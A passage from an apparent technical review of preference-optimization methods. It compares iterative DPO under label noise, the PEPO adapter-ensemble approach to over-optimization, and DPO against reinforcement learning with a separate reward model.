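Ordinary iterative DPO kept improving with clean labels but got worse in the third round when 10% of the labels were flipped. The drop of 1.8 points is small for a test of about 1,000 prompts, but on prompts from UltraFeedback the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. Merging restores some of the pull towards earlier models, and its success suggests that a full reset removes too much of it. The merged reference also did better by 6.9 points with no flipped labels, so protection from added noise can't fully explain its advantage. The results come from one small model and three rounds, and the reward model that labelled the later pairs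 has biases that random flips don't reproduce.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, keep the reference model fixed and deal with unreliable labels by training several small adapters on separate parts of the data. Their method, PEPO, gives a response a high probability only if all the adapters do. A response that wins its only comparison by luck can then gain probability under one adapter but not the rest. For a finite set of responses, they prove that PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee requires the data to cover every policy. They report improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. However, PEPO generates responses more slowly, particularly when the adapters disagree, and it isn't designed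 to find good responses that the data lack.

### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Experiments comparing DPO with reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model mostly favour reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues cite three from 2024. Tang and colleagues repeatedly got better results from online methods and concluded that sampling from the policy was essential. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat offline DPO. Tajwar and colleagues found that pairwise losses and fresh samples each helped, and recommended combining them.

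These comparisons are better evidence for fresh samples than for updating the reference model, because RLHF usually keeps its reference model fixed. They don't isolate the effect of fresh samples, though, because reinforcement learning also adds a reward model that can score any number of new responses and computes the KL penalty on the policy's own text. HyPO's gains over DPO suggest that this penalty alone accounts for some of the difference.

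Reinforcement learning may raise win rates without correcting the wrong rankings that DPO leaves. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF together barely changed Llama 2 7B's ranking accuracy. On-policy training uses responses that the policy generates itself, so it probably has little direct effect on how the policy ranks stored responses from other sources.
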